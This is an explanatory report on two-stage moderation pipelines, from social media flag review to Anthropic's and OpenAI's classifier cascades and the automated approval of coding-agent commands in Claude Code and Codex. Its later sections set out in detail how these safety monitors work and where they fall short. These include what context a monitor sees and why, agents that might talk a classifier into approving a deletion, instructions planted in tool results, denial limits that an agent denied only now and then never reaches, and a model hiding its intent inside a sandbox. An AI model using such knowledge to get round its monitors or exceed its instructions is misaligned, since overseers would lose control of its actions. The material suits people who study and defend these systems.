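# Two-stage moderation pipelines: automated review of automated flags, and human oversight

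## What a two-stage moderation pipeline is, and what its second stage can do

Content moderation means finding material that breaks a platform's rules or the law, and deciding what to do about it. Social media companies moderate posts, videos and advertisements. AI companies moderate what people ask chatbots, what the chatbots answer and, more recently, what AI agents do on a user's computer, as in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. There is usually far too much traffic to inspect every item carefully, so many operators split the job into two stages. First, a detector that is fast and cheap to run screens everything and flags whatever looks suspicious. Then a slower reviewer looks only at the flagged items and decides what to do with them.

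The detector is the first stage of the pipeline and the reviewer is the second. A flag is only a signal that an item may break a rule, not a decision. For years, the reviewers were people working through a queue. Now the reviewer is often a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can take a written policy and a post as input and return a judgement on whether the post breaks the policy. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, handed roughly half of its human review requests to such models in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

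### One post, two pipelines

Suppose a man writes under a friend's photo: "You're dead on Saturday." The two of them play football on opposing sides that day.

In the older kind of pipeline, the post first goes through a classifier, a model trained on past decisions to recognise threats. The classifier returns a score, say 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Software flags every post that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator, say 0.7. King and Gotimer (2020), both directors at Facebook at the time, described the next step there in *How We Review Content*. If the system rated a violation as nearly certain, it could remove the post without review. Less certain cases went to human reviewers, ordered by how widely the post was spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely a violation was.

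After some wait, a reviewer opens the football post. Moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds for such a decision, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, a 2025 study. The reviewer scrolls down, sees the friend's reply about shin pads and dismisses the flag, so the post stays up. Had the reviewer confirmed the flag, the platform would have taken the post down, and the author could have appealed for another human review. The reviewer's decision also becomes a training example for the classifier. Over thousands of such decisions, the classifier becomes more accurate, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022).

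The detector, threshold and flag stay the same, but a language model replaces the queue. Software sends the model the post, the platform's rule on threats and any context the operator has chosen to include, and asks whether the post breaks the rule.

TikTok runs a pipeline of this sort for video, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, describe in some detail. Its first stage compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples and passes on only the videos that resemble them, which removes 97.5 per cent of the traffic. A language model that can also process images then answers yes or no. Behind that one-word answer are two raw scores, a for "yes" and b for "no", and software converts them into a probability of violation:

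p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The operator compares p with a threshold it chooses, so it can adjust the second stage as well as the first. In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the new system raised the volume of automatic action by 41 per cent, and adding the language model improved precision by 19 per cent. Wang and colleagues give no miss rate for the live system, though they concede that the first stage can miss violations.

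The outcome for the football post depends heavily on what context the operator gives the model. If the friend's reply is included, p might be 0.1, and the pipeline dismisses the flag without anyone having seen it. Without the reply, p might be 0.9, in which case the pipeline removes the post and its author is the first person to learn of the case.

### Thresholds and error measures

Lowering a detector's threshold makes it miss fewer violations but flag more harmless posts. For example, if 200 of 10,000 posts break a rule, the base rate (the share of violations before any screening) is 2 per cent. A detector with a low threshold might flag 180 of the violations and miss 20, a miss rate of 10 per cent. It might also flag 490 of the 9,800 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The reviewer would then receive 670 posts, of which only 180 are violations, so precision (the share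 of flagged posts that are violations) would be 27 per cent.

Even with a false positive rate of 5 per cent, most flagged posts are harmless because harmless posts far outnumber violations. The detector flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 harmless posts, which is 490, and 90 per cent of the 200 violations, which is 180. If only 20 posts in 10,000 broke the rule, the same detector with the same error rates would catch 18 of them and flag 499 harmless posts, and precision would fall below 4 per cent. Overall accuracy is even more misleading than the false positive rate. In the original example, a detector that never flagged anything would classify 98 per cent of posts correctly, compared with 95 per cent for the detector that finds most of the violations.

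The operator can raise the threshold, or keep it low and add a second stage. In the table's last row, the second stage reviews the 670 flags and clears 441 of the 490 harmless posts. It also mistakenly clears 18 of the 180 real violations.

| | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless posts marked | Miss rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone, low threshold | 180 | 20 | 490 | 10% | 5% | 27% |
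| First stage alone, high threshold | 140 | 60 | 98 | 30% | 1% | 59% |
| Low threshold, then second stage | 162 | 38 | 49 | 19% | 0.5% | 77% |

With these invented numbers the two-stage version beats the high threshold on every measure. That is the engineering argument for the whole arrangement, and *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024) makes it for advertising: a model that only selects candidates for review can be less precise than a model whose labels are final. The gain has a price, however. The 20 violations that the detector missed are gone for good, since the second stage never sees them, and the second stage has added 18 misses of its own. (The pipeline's false positive rate is the product of two rates, 5 per cent of harmless posts and then 10 per cent of the harmless posts among the flags.)

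Real systems sit at very different points on this scale. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, studied Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. They checked 1,000 random posts by hand and judged 2.7 per cent unsafe. The platform's own moderation, part software and part human, flagged no safe posts, but it caught only 12 per cent of the violations. Google's Gemini 3.5, with the full Bluesky policy in its instructions, caught 67 per cent, but 45 per cent of its flags were wrong. These percentages are rough because the sample contained only some 27 violations, and "unsafe" reflects the researchers' agreed judgement. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that a platform with perfect precision may be missing most of what its rules forbid.

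### Why operators automate the second look

Meta once told the Oversight Board, the body it set up to review its hardest content decisions, that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The Board observed that even 99 per cent accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily. Having a person spend 20 seconds on each attempt would take about 70,000 eight-hour shifts a day.

Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, compared the cost of having people and language models review 1,500 videos. Professional reviewers, who watched at most the first minute of each video, cost $974, or about 65 cents a video. The six models cost between $25 and $459, and one of the two most accurate cost about two cents a video. People were more accurate, scoring 0.98 on F1, which combines precision with the share of violations caught, while the models scored 0.86 to 0.91. The comparison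 favors the people, because the reviewers' own labels, with a senior colleague checking a sample, served as the truth. The models are also old by now. The price gap probably matters more to an operator than either of these caveats, since it is wide enough to pay for several model reviews of every video.

Language models still take too much computation to run on everything, so pipelines use a lighter detector first. TikTok's two-stage design uses 1.5 per cent of the computation needed to run the language model on every video.

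Speed is harder to compare fairly. In the Bluesky study, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, processed about 49 posts a minute with the complete policy in its instructions. A moderator who takes 10 to 30 seconds per post reviews two to six a minute. An operator can also start more copies of a model when traffic surges, but can't do the same with trained staff.

Companies also cite consistency as a reason to use AI. Majumdar and colleagues count more than 26,000 words in Meta's content policy and more than 10,000 in TikTok's, and no reviewer can keep all of that in mind during a 20-second review. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists better consistency among AI's contributions, along with coverage of languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, points out that human moderators often disagree with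 one another, yet their decisions serve as the "ground truth" for training and testing automated systems. A model can be more consistent than a group of reviewers and still be wrong, and giving it the whole rulebook does not guarantee that it uses all the rules. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated, each left about half of the 177 rules uncited, though some of those rules may not have been relevant to the sample.

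The last reason is the harm the work does to moderators. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us*, they often screen thousands of graphic images or videos a day, which directly affects their levels of distress. The two-stage design makes this worse in one respect, because it filters out most ordinary posts and leaves reviewers with a higher proportion of violations. In the worked example, violations make up 2 per cent of all posts but 27 per cent of those the reviewer sees. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reported that moderators in Kenya were still pressing Meta over damage to their mental health in November 2026. The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, count relief for reviewers among the possible benefits of Meta's new systems. The digital-rights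 group EFF calls this relief the main benefit of automated moderation, but adds that the people who train the models face much the same material.

These motives all existed before 2020, when the pandemic sent many reviewers home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that human reviewers normally cleared millions of automatically flagged videos each quarter. With fewer reviewers available, the company could either limit removals to what the remaining staff could check or let its detectors remove videos unchecked, and it chose the latter. Removals more than doubled from one quarter to the next, and more than tripled for violent extremism and child safety. Uploaders appealed against fewer than 3 per cent of removals, but they won half of those appeals, up from a quarter. People who appeal are not a random sample, so this figure does not give the error rate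 for all removals, but its rise is what one would expect when a pipeline loses its second stage.

Facebook announced in August 2020 that automated systems would review content first for all types of violation. EFF had warned that spring that emergency measures tend to outlast the emergency, and in 2026 it concluded that automated moderation had become permanent. Many of the removals in 2020 were never reviewed a second time. Operators can use a language model to restore that second review without rehiring the human reviewers.

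### Four jobs for a second stage

"Review" covers several kinds of decision, and it matters which of them an operator has handed over.

The second stage's simplest job is to confirm or dismiss a flag by classifying the flagged item as a violation or not. A flag is dismissed when the second stage clears the item and no action follows. *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (2024) describes an early system that leans towards dismissal. It selects advertisers whose ads the ordinary classifiers have probably flagged too often, summarizes each advertiser's ads, and has a language model reclassify the advertiser.

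Operators that give a model this same job can still treat their users differently, depending on what happens to a post while it awaits the second stage. Under confirmatory review, the operator acts only if both stages find a violation, and leaves the post up until then. Other operators may hide a post at the first flag and restore it if the second stage clears it. The final decisions contain the same errors either way, but when the platform hides posts first, every false positive from the detector hides an acceptable post at least temporarily.

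Choosing the penalty is a separate job, which takes an item and a finding or prediction about it and outputs an action from a fixed list. Meta said in 2022 that one model predicted whether a post was, say, hate speech, and a separate system then decided whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people saw it, or send it to human reviewers. Chatbot operators face a similar choice. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) treat the placement of a filter and the consequence of a flag as independent decisions. A filter can check the user's request, the chatbot's response or both, and a flag can lead to a block or a rewritten response. They score each combination by how often users get a useful answer and how often they see a harmful one, so a needlessly harsh penalty counts against the system even if the flag was correct.

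A second stage can also handle escalation, deciding which cases to settle automatically and which to send to a person. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. A language model labels each item with one of four answers: yes, no, inconclusive for lack of evidence, or inconclusive because the policy doesn't settle the case. A small statistical model, trained on cases with known answers, then uses the language model's output to estimate how likely the label is to be correct. If the estimate falls below a cut-off, the case goes to a person. The cut-off depends on how much a human review costs compared with an undetected error. In the paper's experiments that ratio was about 0.64 and the best cut-off was around one half, so people received roughly those cases in which the model was more likely wrong than right. Cases that lack evidence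 go to a senior reviewer, while those the policy doesn't settle go to whoever writes the policy. Huang considers sorting hard cases from easy ones a better use of language models than pursuing more accurate verdicts.

Ordering the human queue can amount to deciding cases, because reviewers who never finish the queue never reach the items at the bottom. King and Gotimer wrote that under Facebook's new approach, reviewers would be less likely to look at less severe reports that few people were seeing.

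The remaining job is deciding an appeal, which begins only when the affected user objects to an action the platform has taken. The reviewer has the item, the original decision and the user's argument, and either upholds the decision or reverses it. Suppose the platform removed the football post and its author replied that the two men were about to play a match. A model that considered this reply and restored the post would be deciding an appeal. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google staff, describes a more limited role, in which a conversational agent collects the user's side of the story and summarises it for a human reviewer. Meta says that people make the final decision when users appeal against having their accounts disabled. Appeals can correct only the actions that users contest, so they do nothing about violations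 that the pipeline let through.

### Arrangements that look similar

A review step counts as a second stage if the reviewer sees an item only because an earlier detector flagged it, and if the reviewer's answer can change what happens to that item.

Several detectors that vote at once don't form a two-stage pipeline. Three models might each examine every post, with the majority deciding. None of them waits for another's flag, so two can outvote a third that missed a violation. A second stage can't correct a missed violation, because it can only dismiss flags or let them stand. Kath and colleagues also describe debates, in which one model argues for a violation, another argues against, and a third gives the verdict. If an operator holds such a debate only over flagged posts, the three models together make up one second stage.

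A detector can also search the posts that the first one did not flag. Majumdar and colleagues took the 1,000 unlabelled Bluesky posts that most resembled posts the platform had moderated, and judged 34.6 per cent of them unsafe. Because they selected the posts for that resemblance, the figure is a poor estimate of the rate among unlabelled posts in general. It does show that unflagged traffic can contain many violations similar to those a platform already catches, and a second stage that reviews only flags cannot find them. Searching unflagged posts lowers the miss rate but tends to create new false positives, the reverse of what a second stage does.

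A quality audit is usually not a second stage, because it leaves the decisions it checks unchanged. The auditor takes a sample of finished decisions, checks them against a better standard and reports an error rate. Huang recounts that Facebook has used panels of three reviewers to evaluate the decisions of its front-line moderators. If the auditor also reverses the mistakes it finds, the audit becomes a late second stage for the sampled posts, but the rest of the traffic gets no further review.

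### Hard cases

Some operators may call one model twice, first with a short instruction to flag anything suspicious and then with a longer one to examine each flag carefully. This is a two-stage pipeline by the two questions above, because the second call sees only flagged items and its answer counts. It is less clear how much the second call adds. Majumdar and colleagues gave the same models four versions of Bluesky's policy, from bare labels to the full text, and 95 to 96 per cent of the answers stayed the same. But the detailed versions also roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. Both can be true when a model flags few posts. If it flags 8 posts in 100 under the short instruction and 4 of those under the long one, 96 of its 100 answers are unchanged, but half of its flags are gone. An operator therefore has to measure agreement on the flagged items alone to know whether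 a second call is worth making.

When a single classifier has two thresholds, some posts can skip the second stage. Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 0.95 and sends those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a reviewer. Posts above 0.95 go through only one stage, whatever the company calls the system, so there is no check for the detector's confident mistakes before removal.

In the Google Ads system that the 2024 paper on scaling up reviews describes, a language model labels some image ads, and software then copies those labels to images that look similar. An ad can therefore carry the second stage's verdict even though the second stage never examined it. The software assigns that verdict using a similarity score, so it also copies any error in the original label to every matching image.

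In the last case, a person makes the final decision. Kath and colleagues describe language models that condense long comment threads or video transcripts for human reviewers. Suppose a reviewer receives only the summary "user threatens acquaintance with death on a named day" and clicks to confirm. This nominally keeps a human in the loop, since the reviewer decides the case before anything happens to the post, but the reviewer can catch only the errors that show in the summary. The summary leaves out the shin pads, so even a careful reviewer won't learn about them from it. If the reviewer can open the original thread and has time to read it, the reviewer is a third stage that can correct the second. Without that access, the language model has in practice decided what the post means, and the reviewer decides only whether a post with that meaning breaks the rule.

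## Two-stage safeguards on chatbots and coding agents

AI companies use two-stage pipelines to decide whether a chatbot's user receives an answer and whether a coding agent's command runs. Someone is usually waiting for the decision, so there is no time for a queue of human reviewers like Facebook's. With coding agents, the second stage now reviews the risky commands that users previously had to approve one by one.

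### Screening conversations for weapons help

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, to refuse requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some people try to get around that training with prompts called jailbreaks, so Anthropic also runs classifiers that check each conversation and can stop a reply. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

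The first version of Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check Claude's reply without the prompt. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but added almost 24 per cent to the cost of running Claude and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the reply alongside the prompt while Claude is still writing. Paid attackers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often, but it needed 50 per cent more computation than the pair.

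To reduce computation, the researchers added a smaller model as a first stage. It read every exchange and sent about 10 per cent of them to the second stage, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 with extra training for this task. This intermediate cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone. The newer model and more efficient software had already cut computation to a third, so the cascade itself accounts for a factor of about 1.8.

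As with Google's ads, the first stage can be less precise because its flags are not final. A single classifier that flagged 10 per cent of traffic would refuse 100,000 of every million exchanges, nearly all of them harmless. In the cascade, the second stage reviews those 100,000 flags and refuses about 360. Because a mistaken flag at the first stage only triggers another model run, the operator can set that stage's threshold much lower, limited by its computing budget rather than by users' tolerance for refusals. Anthropic chose a threshold at which the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from its earlier tests.

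The small model still accounted for about 77 per cent of the cascade's cost, because it ran on everything. The final system replaces it with something far cheaper. As Claude generates each token (a word or part of a word), its neural network produces activations, long lists of numbers that it needs anyway to choose the next token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

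z = w · a + b

Here a stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant. The higher z is, the more likely the exchange is to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

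Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. This makes training difficult because many harmful conversations begin with sentences that could just as well begin harmless ones. Ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring such an opening as harmless and push its estimate towards 50 per cent. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored highest, so it could score the opening as harmless and still learn from what followed. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not cause a whole reply to be flagged.

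When the probe's running score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the Haiku classifier, which produces a score of its own. Software then combines the two:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The second stage therefore doesn't automatically overrule the first. Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero, and the classifier returns −3, a fairly confident rating of "harmless". If the probe's score was 2, the final score is −0.25 and the reply continues. If the probe's score was 4, the final score is 0.85 and the system refuses. The researchers kept the probe's score because the probe's and classifier's rankings of attack attempts were less similar than those of two ordinary classifiers, which suggests that each catches some attacks the other misses.

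Anthropic ran the final system in the background on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the system marked 0.05 per cent of all traffic for refusal, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges.

| System | Sent to a second stage | Computation (old pair = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
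| Old pair of classifiers | none | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | none | 150 | 0.038% |
| Intermediate cascade | about 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | about 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier and adds roughly 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The 0.05 per cent refusal rate is a share of all traffic. Anthropic describes these as refusals of harmless queries, but some were presumably correct. Anthropic also reports an 87 per cent drop from the original system, based on the 0.38 per cent published for the 2025 system. The drop is about a third when measured against the old pair as Cunningham and colleagues ran it, and the intermediate cascade refused less than the final system does.

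The evidence on attacks is even more limited. In about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours, testers found one high-risk weakness in the final system, meaning an attack that extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. They had found five in 569,000 attempts on the intermediate cascade. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find 1.7, so finding only one does not prove that the final system is better. It is more encouraging that nobody found a jailbreak for the final system that worked on all eight questions, since expert testers outside the paid programme did find some for the intermediate one.

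No person takes part in any of these decisions. A refusal comes from two pieces of software, the first of which is part of the same computation that was producing the answer.

### A first stage that asks only about the topic

OpenAI developed its two-stage safeguard against biological misuse for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own. It was the first product the company treated as having "High" biological and chemical capability. According to the system card for GPT-5, a document on the model's risks and safeguards, a fast classifier first determines whether content is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, compares the content with a list of threat categories and determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI says the system covers all traffic to GPT-5's reasoning models and checks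 the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final output.

The categories range from weaponization, which OpenAI believes has almost no legitimate use, through high-risk "dual-use" work, such as modifying a self-replicating organism, down to general scientific explanation. Dual-use work is the hardest to judge because the same laboratory help could be used to develop a vaccine or a weapon.

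In Anthropic's cascade, a flag means that an exchange looks suspicious, while in OpenAI's it means only that the exchange concerns biology, so the classifier should flag even a student's question about cell division. This gives the second stage more harmless material to read, but it makes the first stage's task easier, because the classifier only has to notice the biology and doesn't have to tell a dangerous question from an ordinary one or recognise an attack.

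In OpenAI's tests, the topical classifier recognised 96 per cent of the biology-related conversations, and about a quarter of the conversations it flagged were about something else. The reasoning model caught 84 per cent of the content it was supposed to catch, and 35 per cent of its flags were wrong. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and borderline cases between high and low risk, so its error rates on ordinary biology questions may be very different. OpenAI says that it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content and that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

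In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight reasoning model that judges content against a written policy. Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can change a rule without retraining the model. OpenAI said at the time that, to save time and money, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose the content that its own reasoning model examines.

By September 2026, OpenAI had extended the two tiers to cybersecurity. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the second tier as a "safety reasoner" similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. The first tier now combines text classifiers with classifiers that read the model's activations, much as Anthropic's probe does, and content flagged by any of them goes to the reasoner. If the reasoner puts a response in a high-risk category, the system blocks it.

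Higher-risk uses get a further check during generation. When the activations suggest that the model is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the rest or lets it continue. Like hiding a post at the first flag, this prevents anyone from copying correctly flagged content, but makes users wait briefly when there is a false alarm. With GPT-5, OpenAI also reserved the right to withhold output from flagged users of its programming interface until the monitor had cleared it.

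All of these steps are automatic. People help decide what to do about an account. For GPT-5, OpenAI described a mix of automated systems and human review, with experts on biological threats, to find and ban users who were trying to create a biological weapon. In extreme cases, it might notify the police. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes another automated step before human review. Accounts that reach a risk threshold may go to "deeper automated review" and, in certain cases, to manual review. Possible consequences include closer monitoring, stricter blocking, loss of access to some capabilities, and suspension or a ban. OpenAI doesn't specify which of these require a person's approval.

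A virologist with a legitimate question may therefore have an answer blocked without any person reviewing it. OpenAI's main remedy is to let vetted organisations apply in advance for a more permissive version of the system, which keeps some blocks and all monitoring. The company concedes that enforcement against whole accounts is imprecise in a field where good and bad uses look alike.

In one outside test, the pipeline made up for a fault in the model itself. SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, examined several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. It reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early variant without the biological classifiers rarely refused the requests in this test, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused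 all of them even without the classifiers.

OpenAI also looks for cases where the user has asked for nothing wrong but the model exceeds its instructions, for example by deleting data. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response when OpenAI's own staff use AI: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The version for customers can pause or end a conversation, and in some products the user then reads an explanation and decides whether to resume. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before this monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent. The permission systems on coding agents avoid this problem by making the agent wait before it acts.

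### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, and over time many stopped paying close attention. Users who wanted fewer prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that must be configured for each new capability, or turn off the checks. Auto mode is a third option, in which a model decides whether to approve the agent's actions.

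Suppose a user tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project that programmers create while working on changes. The agent first reads some files. Reading can't alter anything, so the tool is on a fixed allowlist and runs immediately. Next, the agent updates a document in the project folder. Auto mode also permits this without review, because version control software records every change and lets the user inspect the edit afterwards. The agent then issues a command to delete a group of branches from the team's shared server. This command is not on the allowlist and affects something outside the project folder, so it goes to a classifier.

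The classifier, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system, works in two stages. First the model produces a single token, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". A "no" lets the command run. After a "yes", the model receives the same text again, except that the final instruction now asks it to reason carefully before deciding. The second call can reuse most of the computation from the first, so it needs less computation than a fresh review would.

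In the reasoning stage, the model checks the command against more than twenty rules on what to block, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user has authorised. It has to judge the command's real effect, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the script's contents count. Under the instructions, anything the agent chose by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The user in the example may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and deletion from the server is hard to undo, so the classifier should block the command.

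Both stages call the same model, the arrangement in which it was unclear how much the second call would add. Here the second call, the reasoning stage, makes a large difference. It removes most of the filter's false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped. The two calls differ only in the last instruction and in how much room the model has to reason, which is evidently enough to make the second call more lenient.

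Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but withholds the agent's explanations and the results that its tools return. It withholds the explanations because the agent might persuade the classifier that a deletion is safe, or that the user had implicitly approved it. It withholds the tool results because a web page or file can contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate detector scans those results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

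The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool results, so if the agent cancels a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. But when Anthropic added the explanations and tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. It caught the most when it saw only the commands, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

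Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has since spent two weeks testing auto mode with synthetic attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context about the surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of Apollo's attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. When a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier now also receives a report on what would be lost.

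After a block, the agent keeps running. It receives the refusal and the reason, along with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the decision, so a mistaken block usually means only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or shuts down if it is running as a background process with no user present.

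### From option to default

Auto mode was at first opt-in. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that from 14 August auto mode would be the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set another mode. It remained optional for Enterprise customers and for people using Claude through the API or cloud providers, though Anthropic planned to make it the default for them too within about a month. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them.

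In about ten weeks, automated approval went from an option for programmers to the default for ordinary subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with several comparisons between auto mode and human approval, including a study with 1,053 paid testers and a re-grading of real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. The old default was already giving less protection than it appeared to, because by then users were approving 97 per cent of permission prompts and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

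People still make some decisions in auto mode. The classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it, so a user who wants that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but they have to remember to do so because the software no longer pauses for their approval.

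### A sandbox in place of the first classifier

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has had a comparable feature, Auto-review, since April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and runs in a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that usually limits it to the current project. Codex must request approval to act outside those limits. Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

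The sandbox serves as the first stage, but it enforces a boundary without estimating danger. A request to fetch an ordinary web page crosses that boundary just as a request to upload a password file would, so the reviewer has to separate the few risky requests from many routine ones. The advantage is predictability, since the operating system applies the same limits however the agent words its request.

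*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. A 99 per cent approval rate looks much like the habitual clicking of "yes" that auto-review is supposed to replace, so it matters whether the reviewer denies the right 1 per cent. On artificial test cases, it denied 90 per cent of actions that went too far beyond the user's request, and 99 per cent of those in which planted instructions were meant to make the agent run hostile code or send data out.

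OpenAI gives its reviewer more evidence than Anthropic does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool results and the proposed action. It can also make read-only lookups, though it rarely does. OpenAI withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning. With the tool results, the reviewer could check where the name "abc123" came from. But it also reads material that an attacker may have written and explanations that may be wrong, both of which Anthropic removed.

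The rules for repeated denials also differ. Codex interrupts the agent's work on a request after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. An agent denied once every hundred reviews would reach Claude Code's limit of twenty total denials after about 2,000 reviews, and a person would then have to look. In Codex, the same agent could continue indefinitely because its denials would be too far apart to trigger either limit. Codex's rule is better suited to an agent that suddenly starts attempting actions that get denied, while Claude Code's also catches denials that build up slowly.

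A Codex user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The user's decision used to be final, but now the request goes back to the second-stage reviewer, which takes the approval into account as evidence and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Trajectory Labs, an outside company hired by Anthropic, tested both products in July 2026 with attacks hidden in the material that the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The reviewers account for only part of the difference. With the permission checks off, 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, compared with 19.03 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would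 otherwise have succeeded, whereas auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, which could change the result.

Both products also let many actions through without review. Auto-review evaluates only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, and Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or submit a request that looks harmless. Claude Code's classifier never examines edits within the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits because a person can review them later through version control, but this protects the user only if someone actually reviews them.

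## Automated second review on social media platforms

Facebook, Instagram and TikTok already had people reviewing flags when language models arrived, so an automated second stage there takes over work from existing staff. Meta first used language models for a second opinion, and about a year and a half later it was using them in place of many of its reviewers.

### From second opinion to replacement

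In January 2025 Meta announced that it had started asking language models for a second opinion on some content before taking action. It was also reducing enforcement more generally. It would keep searching for illegal content and severe violations, but rely more on users to report milder ones. Meta said its system removed too much content. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it removed millions of items every day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks.

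A second opinion of this kind is confirmatory review, in which the model can stop a removal but can't start one. In the same months, Meta also audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Mistakes in the United States fell by half in the first quarter of 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75 per cent by August. Because Meta made these changes together, the figures don't show how much the language models contributed.

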